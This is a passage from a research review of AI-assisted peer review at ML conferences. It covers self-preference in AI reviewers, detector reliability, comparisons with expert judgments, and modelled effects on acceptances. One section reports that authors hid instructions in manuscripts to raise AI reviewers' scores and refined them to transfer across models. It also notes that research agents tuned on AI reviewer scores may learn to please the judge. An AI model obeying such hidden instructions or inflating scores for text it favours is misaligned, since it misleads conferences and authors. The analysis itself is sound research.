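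Among ICLR's accepted papers, the regression gave an interaction effect of +0.134 (p = 0.30), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.12 to +0.39. The interval includes the original estimate of 0.376, so the data don't establish that the effect is smaller for accepted papers. Only 164 of the paper-review pairs in this group combined an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review.

Looking only at accepted papers can also hide a preference, because acceptance depends on the ratings. Suppose the area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend decisions, give human reviews more weight. AI-assisted papers get lower human ratings, so they need more luck with their human reviewers to be accepted. The accepted ones will have human ratings that are too high for their quality, and the AI-assisted reviews will look less generous by comparison.

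Discussion among reviewers adds to the problem. Sharma and colleagues had only the final ratings. In the data that Arbuzov and colleagues analyzed, ratings of the same paper moved closer together mainly when ICLR later accepted it.

The regressions found a significant interaction effect for NeurIPS 2025 (+0.183, p = 0.031), but not for NeurIPS 2024 (+0.281, p = 0.19) or ICML 2025 (+0.085, p = 0.39). Sharma and colleagues describe the results for NeurIPS and ICML as similarly null. All the same-paper comparisons of accepted or mostly accepted papers also point toward favoritism.

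| Papers | AI-assisted papers | Interaction effect | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025, accepted | 94 | +0.121 | 0.16 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 29 | +0.269 | 0.14 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 66 | +0.151 | 0.10 |

Combining the three p-values with Stouffer's method, which adds up the evidence from separate tests, gives an overall p-value of about 0.03. Compression can't explain much of this result, because human reviewers rated the AI-assisted and human papers in these samples almost equally. Reviewers who use AI may therefore have a small preference for AI-assisted papers, even though GPT-4o showed none when it reviewed accepted papers alone. The study provides stronger evidence against a large preference.

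### How reliable the AI labels are

Labeling errors make any real preference look smaller. The method flagged so few papers that if it wrongly flagged even 1% of human papers, about 30% of the "AI-assisted" group would be human papers. If a fifth of the "human" group were also AI-assisted papers that the method missed, a true preference of 0.2 points would appear as about 0.1. Errors in labeling the reviews would shrink the measured preference further.

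The word lists come from older OpenAI models, so they may miss text by Claude or Gemini, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Authors who edit out the words that models overuse will also escape detection. The flagged papers may therefore come disproportionately from careless authors, which could partly explain the papers' low ratings.

Newer detectors don't rely on fixed word lists, but they give different estimates of how much text is AI-written. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two of them on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

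| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human-written, refined by a model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Pangram) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The detectors disagree mainly on reviews where a model might have formed the opinion itself or only put a person's opinion into words. This difference matters for studying favoritism because a model that only polishes the wording has little chance to influence the rating. Nobody knows who wrote these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right.

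The checks on Pangram's labels don't settle how the detector treats a human review that ChatGPT has polished. The test on ICLR's 2022 reviews can't show this because those reviews predate ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments from ICLR 2026 and found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. EditLens had labeled 50 of them fully AI-generated and only two fully human. This shows that the detector catches blatant cases, the kind authors are likely to complain about. Dudík describes a test on 50,156 reviews where five detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them.

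No published study appears to have repeated Sharma and colleagues' analysis with a newer detector. Emi came closest, finding that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text got lower ratings and that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher ratings. Emi presents the papers' lower ratings as the opposite of earlier findings that models prefer their own writing, but lower ratings alone don't rule out favoritism. AI-assisted papers also got lower ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data, even from AI-assisted reviews. To test for favoritism, Emi would have had to compare how AI and human reviews rated the same AI-written papers.

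Pangram has published its labels for ICLR 2026, so other researchers could make that comparison. It labeled 9% of the papers as mostly AI text. If AI reviews were spread randomly, about 700 of those papers would have both a fully AI-generated review and one with some human input, compared with 405 AI-assisted papers in the earlier study. A test limited to accepted papers would still be weak, because NeurIPS reports that the detector classified only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

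### Whether AI-assisted reviews change decisions

Leniency can affect which papers are accepted even if it has nothing to do with who wrote them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. GPTZero had wrongly flagged 1.7% of reviews from earlier years, so they subtracted that rate and estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Ratings in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different ratings, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

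To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none and whose other ratings were the same. For example, a paper with human ratings of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted rating of 8 could match one with human ratings of 6, 5 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their matches. For borderline papers, whose shared ratings averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

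The result for borderline papers is fragile. The researchers calculated that a hidden difference between the matched papers could undo it by giving one paper in each pair a 52% chance, instead of 50%, of being the one with the AI-assisted review. A popular topic that attracts both more AI use and more favorable area chairs could produce a difference of that size.

The randomized experiment at ICML 2026 avoids this problem, though it tested rules rather than individual reviews. According to Dudík, Pangram's detector classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban on language models and 37.0% under the looser rule. If each paper had three or four reviews, all under the same rule, the looser rule added about half an AI-assisted review per paper. The *AI Review Lottery* estimate implies that this should have raised acceptance by about 1.6 points. Acceptance rates under the two rules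 differed by half a point (27.0% and 26.5%). An effect of 1.6 points may be too small for the experiment to detect, and the limited help allowed under the looser rule may affect ratings less than having a model write the whole review.

Area chairs use AI too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in 49% of the summaries that area chairs wrote to justify their recommendations for ICLR 2025. Across 2024 and 2025, papers with an AI-assisted summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with the same average rating and the same amount of disagreement among reviewers. This may be because area chairs use AI more often when writing acceptances, which need less detailed criticism than rejections, rather than because the models favor acceptance. When GPT-4o made the decision from the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19.1% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

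### How much information AI reviews add

If AI reviews rate papers within a narrower range than human reviews do, they should also be worse at separating strong papers from weak ones. Baumann and colleagues, who had raised papers' scores from AI reviewers just by rewriting the text, tested this on the real reviews from ICLR 2026. They averaged each paper's human ratings and AI ratings separately, counting a review as AI only if Pangram had labeled it fully AI-generated. They then measured how well each average predicted the conference's decision on the paper.

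Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average rating than a randomly chosen rejected paper, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the AUC was 0.822 for human ratings and 0.710 for AI ratings.

Part of this gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human ratings and 0.751 for AI ratings, so the gap was less than half as large.

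Human ratings could predict decisions better without being more accurate about paper quality, because area chairs read the reviews before deciding and may have given less weight to those that looked AI-written. The 2026 decisions may also be unusual. ICLR reports that someone leaked the identities of many authors and reviewers midway through the discussion period, and that threats and attempted collusion followed, putting reviewers under pressure to change their scores.

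Baumann and colleagues also found that fully AI-generated reviews of different papers resemble one another more than other reviews do. They compared the reviews' embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The gap widened slightly, to 0.495 against 0.471, when they used only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it. AI reviews also tend to be longer, and the gap shrank by about half when they compared reviews of similar length.

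These differences are small, and similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar opinions. The researchers found a clearer sign of shared judgment in the ratings that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 60 papers, which correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human ratings. Human reviewers of the same papers correlated at only 0.14 with one another, so the low figure doesn't suggest that the models were unusually bad at reviewing. But because the models agreed with each other more than the humans did, a second AI review adds less new information than a second human one.

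AI ratings may still add useful information to the human ones. For the same 8,015 papers, averaging the human and AI ratings together raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.884. Either the AI reviews contained information about quality that the human reviews lacked, or the area chairs relied on the AI reviews when making decisions.

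## Comparisons with the judgments of human experts

A model that prefers machine text isn't biased if the machine text is better. One way to check whether it is better is to ask experts who don't know which text a model wrote. Most studies of this kind compare AI reviews with human reviews, so they show more about whether models judge AI-written reviews fairly than about whether they judge AI-written papers fairly.

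### Editors who didn't know the source

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives faculty feedback on drafts before they submit to a journal. Specialists choose reviewers from other universities. The service pays the reviewers well, asks for at least a page and a half of constructive comments, and tells them that good work may lead to another paid assignment. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. The sample contains 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026.

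Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. The other two had no consistent winner. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each of seven areas, such as methods and framing.

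Three former editors of leading journals also each judged ten randomly selected pairs. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that they didn't know a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). The 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 95% if the judgments were independent, and about 56% to 97% if the editors saw the same ten pairs and always agreed. The editors' preference is therefore probably real, although three people may not be typical of editors.

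The editors and GPT-5.5 both preferred the AI reviews, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can recognize a good review, because it chose the AI review almost every time. A judge that picked machine text whatever its quality would have agreed with the editors just as often. A better test would check whether GPT-5.5 chooses the human review when the AI review is clearly worse.

Having an OpenAI model judge Claude's reviews prevents self-preference and largely prevents family preference, but it doesn't prevent source bias. King and Worthington acknowledge this risk, citing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which models favored one another's text over human text. So they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this rewriting, and also when the two reviews were of similar length. Style and length therefore don't explain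 the whole preference. But GPT-5.5 and Claude may also look for the same faults in a paper, and rewriting a human review doesn't change which faults it covers.

The researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that claims in AI reviews written without web search were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human claims. This is evidence of a real difference in quality, but a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. A vague complaint, or a demand for an experiment that nobody in the field would run, would not count as an error.

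The editors' verdicts are the strongest evidence that GPT-5.5's preference was not just a bias specific to models. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors can't judge a review's scientific depth unless they read the paper as closely as an author or reviewer would. These editors had not read the manuscripts. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and that a model generated the list of areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews.

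King and Worthington don't appear to have responded to Heng Li in public, but one of their checks answers a similar objection to the model's judgments. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also had the full manuscript. Nobody repeated the editors' comparison with the full manuscript.

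Comparisons of AI and human reviews at journals have given mixed results. King and Worthington describe a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In another study, of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Heng Li cites a third, in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

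### Scientists who checked each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists who knew the papers' subjects spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' own first-round reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also open the papers' supplementary files and code, and search the web.

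For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and was supported by enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewers of each paper and said which AI reviewers were at least as good as each of those two.

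| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms | At least as good as the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | |

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% against the best human reviewer's 48.2%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). The other two models were not clearly different from the best human. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important.

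Part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from the length of the reviews. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged about nine. A reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the minor ones, which raises the share that are significant. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI reviewers, but judging by the total number of good criticisms, it seems to have helped them on this measure. The scientists rated 544 of the best human reviewers' criticisms as fully positive, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's, which may be why GPT-5.2's whole review matched or beat the best human's less than half the time.

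The scientists probably also knew which reviews came from models, so the 60.0% can't be treated as a blind result. In the survey, they were asked to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones, and the AI criticisms had a distinctive format: a claim followed by quotations and comments.

The scientists' comments support Heng Li's objection to the editors' verdicts. In 37 comments, a scientist pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude, for example, criticized an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in its pollution data, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. An editor who read only the review would have no reason to doubt the criticism. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not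 publishing details that the collaboration keeps internal, as a specialist would expect.

### How much the AI reviewers agree

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of a paper made the same criticism. They had GPT-5.4 compare each of one reviewer's criticisms with each of the other's and decide whether both described the same problem in the same part of the paper. After correcting for GPT-5.4's error rate, they found that 21% of pairs of criticisms matched when both reviewers were AI, compared with 3% when both were human and 5% when one was human and one was AI.

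The limit of five criticisms exaggerates this contrast. Two shared points make up 2 of 16 possible pairs (12.5%) when each reviewer makes four criticisms, but 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each makes nine. Still, the AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so two of them form about 18 pairs, of which 21%, or nearly four, match. By the same calculation, two human reviews have two or three matches, from lists twice as long. The three AI reviewers made largely the same points, even though they came from different companies.

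This is a problem for any study in which one model judges another's review. If GPT-5.5 would have made the same criticisms as Claude, it may rate Claude's review highly for that reason, even without recognizing the style. It would be agreeing with the content, which also partly explains why judges choose their own wrong answers. Such agreement doesn't mean the criticisms are wrong. Of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer raised (about a quarter of the total), the scientists rated 82% as correct.

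### What authors and committee members preferred at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at AAAI-26. The conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review, labeled as such and without a score, in addition to at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could then rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with statements about a review. The organizers received 5,834 responses. The table shows eight of the nine criteria, and a positive number means the AI reviews did better.

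| Criterion | AI advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
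| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One possible reason is that a human reviewer's score could help get a paper rejected, while the AI reviews had no scores, so authors had less reason to resent them. Heng Li also notes that authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as they often must with journal reviewers. Respondents chose to take part, and the AI reviews were labeled, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. Before the trial, 58% had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

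Length may account for some of the advantage in thoroughness. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of those identified by the others. When the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a human. AAAI-26 used a different system, but its respondents also complained about long reviews.

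The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in finance. GPT-4o's scores for correctness and clarity predicted which papers the top journals would publish, but its scores for originality and significance did not, and the newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Journal decisions reflect editors' tastes as well as quality, so this doesn't prove that the models are wrong about importance. But human judgments give more support to a model's preference when it is based on technical correctness than when it is based on how important a paper seems.

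### Higher scores for every paper

Fichtl and colleagues compared human and AI ratings of 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave the papers an average of 4.3 out of 10, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 each gave them 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human scores (0.62), but the other two models' scores were almost unrelated to them. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a milder version of this problem. The model it tested identified many of the same issues as human experts but gave more generous ratings.

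However, not all recent models score papers generously. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three newer models score 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split evenly among rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and papers accepted for talks, the most selective category. The table shows the median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
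|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude were about as strict as the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, and stricter on papers accepted for talks. Only Gemini gave higher scores than the human reviewers in every category. GPT-5.4 may be stricter than GPT-5, but the two studies also used different prompts. Fichtl and colleagues had each model fill in the review form one field at a time, using its earlier answers as context, which could affect the final score.

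Neither study separated AI-written papers from human-written ones, so the high scores are evidence of general leniency, not of a preference for machine text. If a model preferred machine text, its scores would exceed the human scores by more on AI-written papers than on human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues looked for this interaction effect in Gemini's scores at ICLR, but rating compression can also produce it.

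### A conference of AI authors and reviewers

Agents4Science 2025 was a conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, and it also used AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 253 submissions from 1 to 6. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. Human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, then scored the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73.

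These figures suggest that the experts rated the top papers lower than the AI reviewers did. The highest score Gemini could give was 6, so if its scores were generally higher than the experts', a gap of 2.73 means the experts' average was about 3.3 or lower. Some of this difference could be chance, because the organizers had selected the papers with the highest AI scores. But chance is unlikely to explain why Gemini's scores were so much further from the experts' than GPT-5's were. Gemini's review of one paper described it as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper reported only the positive results.

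GPT-5's low scores show that a paper doesn't get a high rating from every model just because a model wrote it. Those scores may have been deserved, since an automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. The conference had no human-written papers for comparison, so its results can't be used to tell whether Gemini was lenient with all papers or favored machine-written ones. Gemini's high scores for ICLR papers can't serve as that comparison, because they came from a later version of Gemini, used a different scale and covered papers that the organizers had not selected for high AI scores.

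### What expert opinion can't settle

Experts disagree about both papers and reviews. Kim and colleagues summarize two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had decided at random, the figure would have been about three-quarters, so their decisions were not purely random, but chance still played a large part.

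In one study, a second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but because they called most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They gave the same significance rating in only 60% of cases. More raters would average out these differences, but not a bias that the raters share.

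Experts may share a bias against machine text. Many AAAI-26 respondents objected to AI reviews on principle, arguing that such reviews undermine trust and human effort in peer review. Someone with that view may mark down a text that they know or suspect a model wrote. Hiding the source helps only if readers can't guess it, and Munger's experience as a journal referee shows that some readers believe they can. This bias could be one reason the annotators in *LLM-REVal* leaned toward the human papers. A study could test for it by asking readers to guess the source after rating a text, then checking whether those who suspected a model gave lower ratings.

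A human bias against the style of AI-written papers would make a fair AI reviewer look biased. Suppose an AI-written paper and a human-written paper are equally good, and an AI reviewer gives both a 6. If human reviewers give the human-written paper a 6 but the AI-written one a 5.5 because of its style, the AI reviewer appears to favor the AI-written paper by half a point.

People and models may also share a bias toward machine text. Companies train models partly on human ratings, so the models learn to write in ways that people like and may favor the same qualities when judging. A long, orderly and confident review could impress both an editor and GPT-5.5 without being more useful to the author, and the editor's agreement with the model would then make the bias harder to detect. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

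Planting errors in papers avoids some of these problems, because the researcher knows which errors a good review should find. Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. The AAAI-26 review system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. But a model planted the flaws, another model judged whether each review had found them, and no human reviewers took the same test. The flaws a model inserts may also be the ones that models find most easily.

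## How a scoring bias could change which science is published

Nobody has traced a conference decision to an AI reviewer's preference for AI-written text, so we can only use measured score differences to estimate the effect on what gets published. The estimate depends heavily on how many papers are close to the acceptance line.

### Near the acceptance line

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) calculated that about 30% of decisions at ICLR 2026 would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level. Reviewers chose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so one level is two points. The calculation used the conference's real ratings and assumed that the papers with the highest averages were accepted, with the cutoff set to match the actual acceptance rate of 29%. In practice, area chairs don't simply rank papers by their averages.

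The biases measured at ICLR are much smaller than two points. Sharma and colleagues estimated an interaction effect of 0.376 points when they compared different papers and 0.096 points when they compared reviews of the same paper. If one of four reviews is AI-assisted, the paper's average rating rises by a quarter of the effect, which is about 0.09 points by the first estimate and 0.02 by the second.

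Reviewers can only change scores by whole levels, so an average bonus of 0.376 points means about 19% of the AI-assisted reviews go up one level. If 30% of those moves flip a decision, the bonus changes the outcome for 5.6% of AI-assisted papers. The smaller estimate gives 1.4%. Pangram's detector labeled about 9% of ICLR 2026 papers, or some 1,750, as mostly AI text. If each had one AI-assisted review, the bonus would have changed roughly 100 decisions under the larger estimate and 25 under the smaller one.

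These figures are rough because Sharma and colleagues measured the effects on an older rating scale, and because the 30% may include acceptances that turn into rejections, which a bonus can't cause. But the method gives a plausible answer in a case where we can compare it with another estimate. *The AI Review Lottery* found 0.14 points of extra generosity at ICLR 2024, which by the same arithmetic would change about 2% of decisions. The study's matched comparison estimated that acceptance rose by 3.1 percentage points.

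A generous rating also doesn't help if the other reviewers and the area chair disagree with it. Sharma and colleagues counted a rating as matching the decision if it was above 5 for an accepted paper or 5 or below for a rejected one. Human ratings matched 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ratings 73.8%. Among papers that another reviewer had rated 5, 91.6% of the AI-assisted mismatches were favorable ratings of papers that ICLR rejected.

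The effect of a bias also depends on which papers benefit. AI-assisted reviews are most lenient toward weak papers, and an extra half point won't get a paper that averages 3 accepted. A bias toward polished writing could matter more. Kitch and Shah found that when a paper scores 1 or 2 out of 4 on its other criteria, one more point on a criterion such as presentation goes with an overall rating about 0.4 points higher. When the other scores are 3 or 4, it goes with a rating about 1.2 points higher.

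### When AI-written papers are common

A conference has a limited number of places, so each paper accepted because of a bias displaces another. Suppose a conference receives 5,000 human-written and 5,000 AI-written papers of equal quality and accepts the top 30%. Suppose also that papers' average ratings follow a bell curve, and that the bias raises the ratings of AI-written papers by a quarter of a standard deviation.

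Without the bonus, the conference would accept 1,500 papers of each kind. With it, the acceptance line rises to 0.65 standard deviations above the human average, and 25.7% of the human papers clear it. An AI-written paper needs to be only 0.40 standard deviations above average before its bonus, and 34.3% of them reach that level. The conference therefore accepts 1,717 AI-written papers and 1,283 human ones. The 217 human papers that lose their places all had higher ratings than the 217 AI-written papers that replace them had before the bonus.

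To compare this with the measured effects, we need the standard deviation of a paper's average rating. Individual ratings at ICLR had a standard deviation of about 1.74 points, and two ratings of the same paper had a correlation of about 0.33 after discussion. The average of four ratings therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. All figures in the table are calculations that apply the two ICLR estimates to the same 10,000 papers.

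| Bonus for AI-written papers | Size in standard deviations | AI-written papers accepted | Human papers accepted | Human papers displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 points in one review of four | 0.02 | 30.3% | 29.7% | 17 |
| 0.376 points in one review of four | 0.08 | 31.3% | 28.7% | 67 |
| The example above | 0.25 | 34.3% | 25.7% | 217 |
| 0.376 points in all four reviews | 0.31 | 35.3% | 24.7% | 265 |

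The example is therefore pessimistic by current measurements. Even with the larger estimate, about four-fifths of all reviews would have to be AI-assisted to produce a bonus that large.

The same bias would have a larger effect at a stricter conference. If the conference accepted only the top 5% of papers, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation would lead it to accept 6.3% of the AI-written papers and 3.7% of the human-written ones. AI-written papers would then make up 63% of accepted papers, compared with 57% when the conference accepts 30%.

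The bias matters less if the AI-written papers are worse, because fewer of them score near the acceptance cutoff. Human reviewers at ICLR rated AI-assisted papers nearly a point lower, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If such papers were too rare to shift the cutoff, about 9.4% of them would clear it without the bias, and 10.8% would if the bias raised their scores by 0.08 standard deviations.

### How the bias could feed itself

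In the example, an AI-written paper is a third more likely to be accepted than an equally good human one. Researchers would then have a reason to let a model write their papers, and the AI-written share would grow. Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 sources on this and similar feedback loops. They found evidence for many of the individual links, but nobody has traced a complete loop.

**Authors rewrite papers to suit AI reviewers.** In experiments, a model raised AI reviewers' scores just by rewriting a paper. An author can also do this repeatedly, keeping only the changes that raise the score. Wang and colleagues describe experiments that refined hidden instructions to the reviewer in this way, and the refined instructions also worked on other AI reviewers. Keeping the reviewer model secret would therefore only partly protect a conference.

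Researchers have found hidden instructions in public manuscripts, which shows that some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers. There is much less evidence on whether authors adapt their ordinary prose for the same purpose. One respondent in the ICML survey that Dudík reports feared a future "where LLMs are used to write papers that pass LLM reviews", but this fear isn't evidence that authors already do this.

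**Published papers already become training data.** Wang and colleagues note that Dolma, the text collection used to train the open model OLMo, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers. Conference decisions may have little effect on which papers models are trained on, because some collections also include preprints, which authors can post whether or not a conference accepts them.

Training models on reviews and decisions could pass on a bias more directly. SPARK, a system that filters new research ideas, uses a judge trained on reviews from OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews. If those reviews favored AI-written papers, the judge could learn the same preference. Models also tend to favor text by models trained on their own output, which could strengthen the preference. But no one has traced a particular AI-written paper or review into a named model's training set and from that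 model to a later decision.

**Developers tune research agents on AI scores.** *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, which learns to write papers from the scores of a second model, CycleReviewer. Developers first train the reviewer to imitate human scores. The reviewer then scores the writer's manuscripts, and training makes the writer more likely to produce text like those that scored well. If the reviewer overrates a certain style, the writer will learn it. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that AI-Scientist-v2 also uses an AI reviewer to improve its papers.

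It is less clear whether higher scores from such training reflect better research. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict which papers would be cited more, and a second model trained with those predictions to propose research ideas. Other language models did most of the judging of those ideas, so the second model may just have learned to propose ideas that language models score highly.

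### What journals certify when papers are cheap

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, analyze these incentives with a mathematical model. In the model, authors divide their effort between substance (the research itself) and presentation. They can publish on a platform that only checks papers for technical validity, or in a journal where reviewers also judge significance. Bichler and Gopal ask whether the journal leads authors to do more substantive work than the platform would.

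The answer depends on how much reviewers reward polish relative to substance. If the only harm in polishing is that it takes effort away from research, the journal helps when

reward for polish / reward for substance < κ / ρ

Here κ measures the effort that polishing takes, and ρ measures how strongly polishing and research compete for an author's time. Suppose κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the limit is 2. If reviewers reward polish 0.8 times as much as substance, that ratio is well below the limit. If AI cuts κ to 0.3, the limit falls to 0.6, and the same reviewers lead authors to do less research than they would for the platform.

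Bichler and Gopal don't model AI reviewers that prefer machine text, but the condition suggests what effect such reviewers would have. If an AI reviewer rewards polish more than a human does, using one could push a journal over the limit even if polishing took as much effort as before.

The result holds only if polishing takes up an author's time. When a model can rewrite a whole paper for 25 cents, ρ may be close to zero, which would make the limit very high. Bichler and Gopal acknowledge that polishing then no longer draws effort away from research. A biased reviewer could still choose the wrong papers, as in the selection example.

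The second part of the model concerns a journal's reputation. When reviewers accept more flawed or trivial papers, acceptance means less, and when more of them arrive, reviews take longer. Both effects drive good authors away, which lowers the journal's reputation further. In a numerical example, 97% of good authors submit when there are 0.1 weak submissions for every potential good one, and 73% do when there are 0.4. At about 0.68, only 29% submit, and with slightly more weak papers, none do.

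Bichler and Gopal chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. They also assumed that reviewers accept weak papers as often as good ones. If reviewers never accepted weak papers, this kind of collapse would not occur. Dudík reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, so there is no sign that authors are leaving that conference, but the total doesn't show whether researchers with the best papers are still submitting them.

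### Whether ICML's matching rule concentrates the bias

A bias would do more damage if AI-written papers went mainly to reviewers who use AI. ICML's 2026 rules could in principle have caused this. Authors chose whether to require reviewers who were banned from using language models. ICML sent papers that required the ban only to reviewers under it, and sent the rest to a mix of reviewers under the ban and reviewers under a looser rule. Authors who required the ban had to be willing to review under it themselves, so people who rely on models had a reason to allow the looser rule for their own papers.

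Sharma and colleagues warned that, because AI-assisted reviews are generally lenient, this could lead ICML to accept more weak AI-assisted papers. Whether it also concentrated an interaction effect depends on how many papers in the second group were AI-written. We can't tell that from the declaration, which covered only how reviewers could work, not how authors had written their papers.

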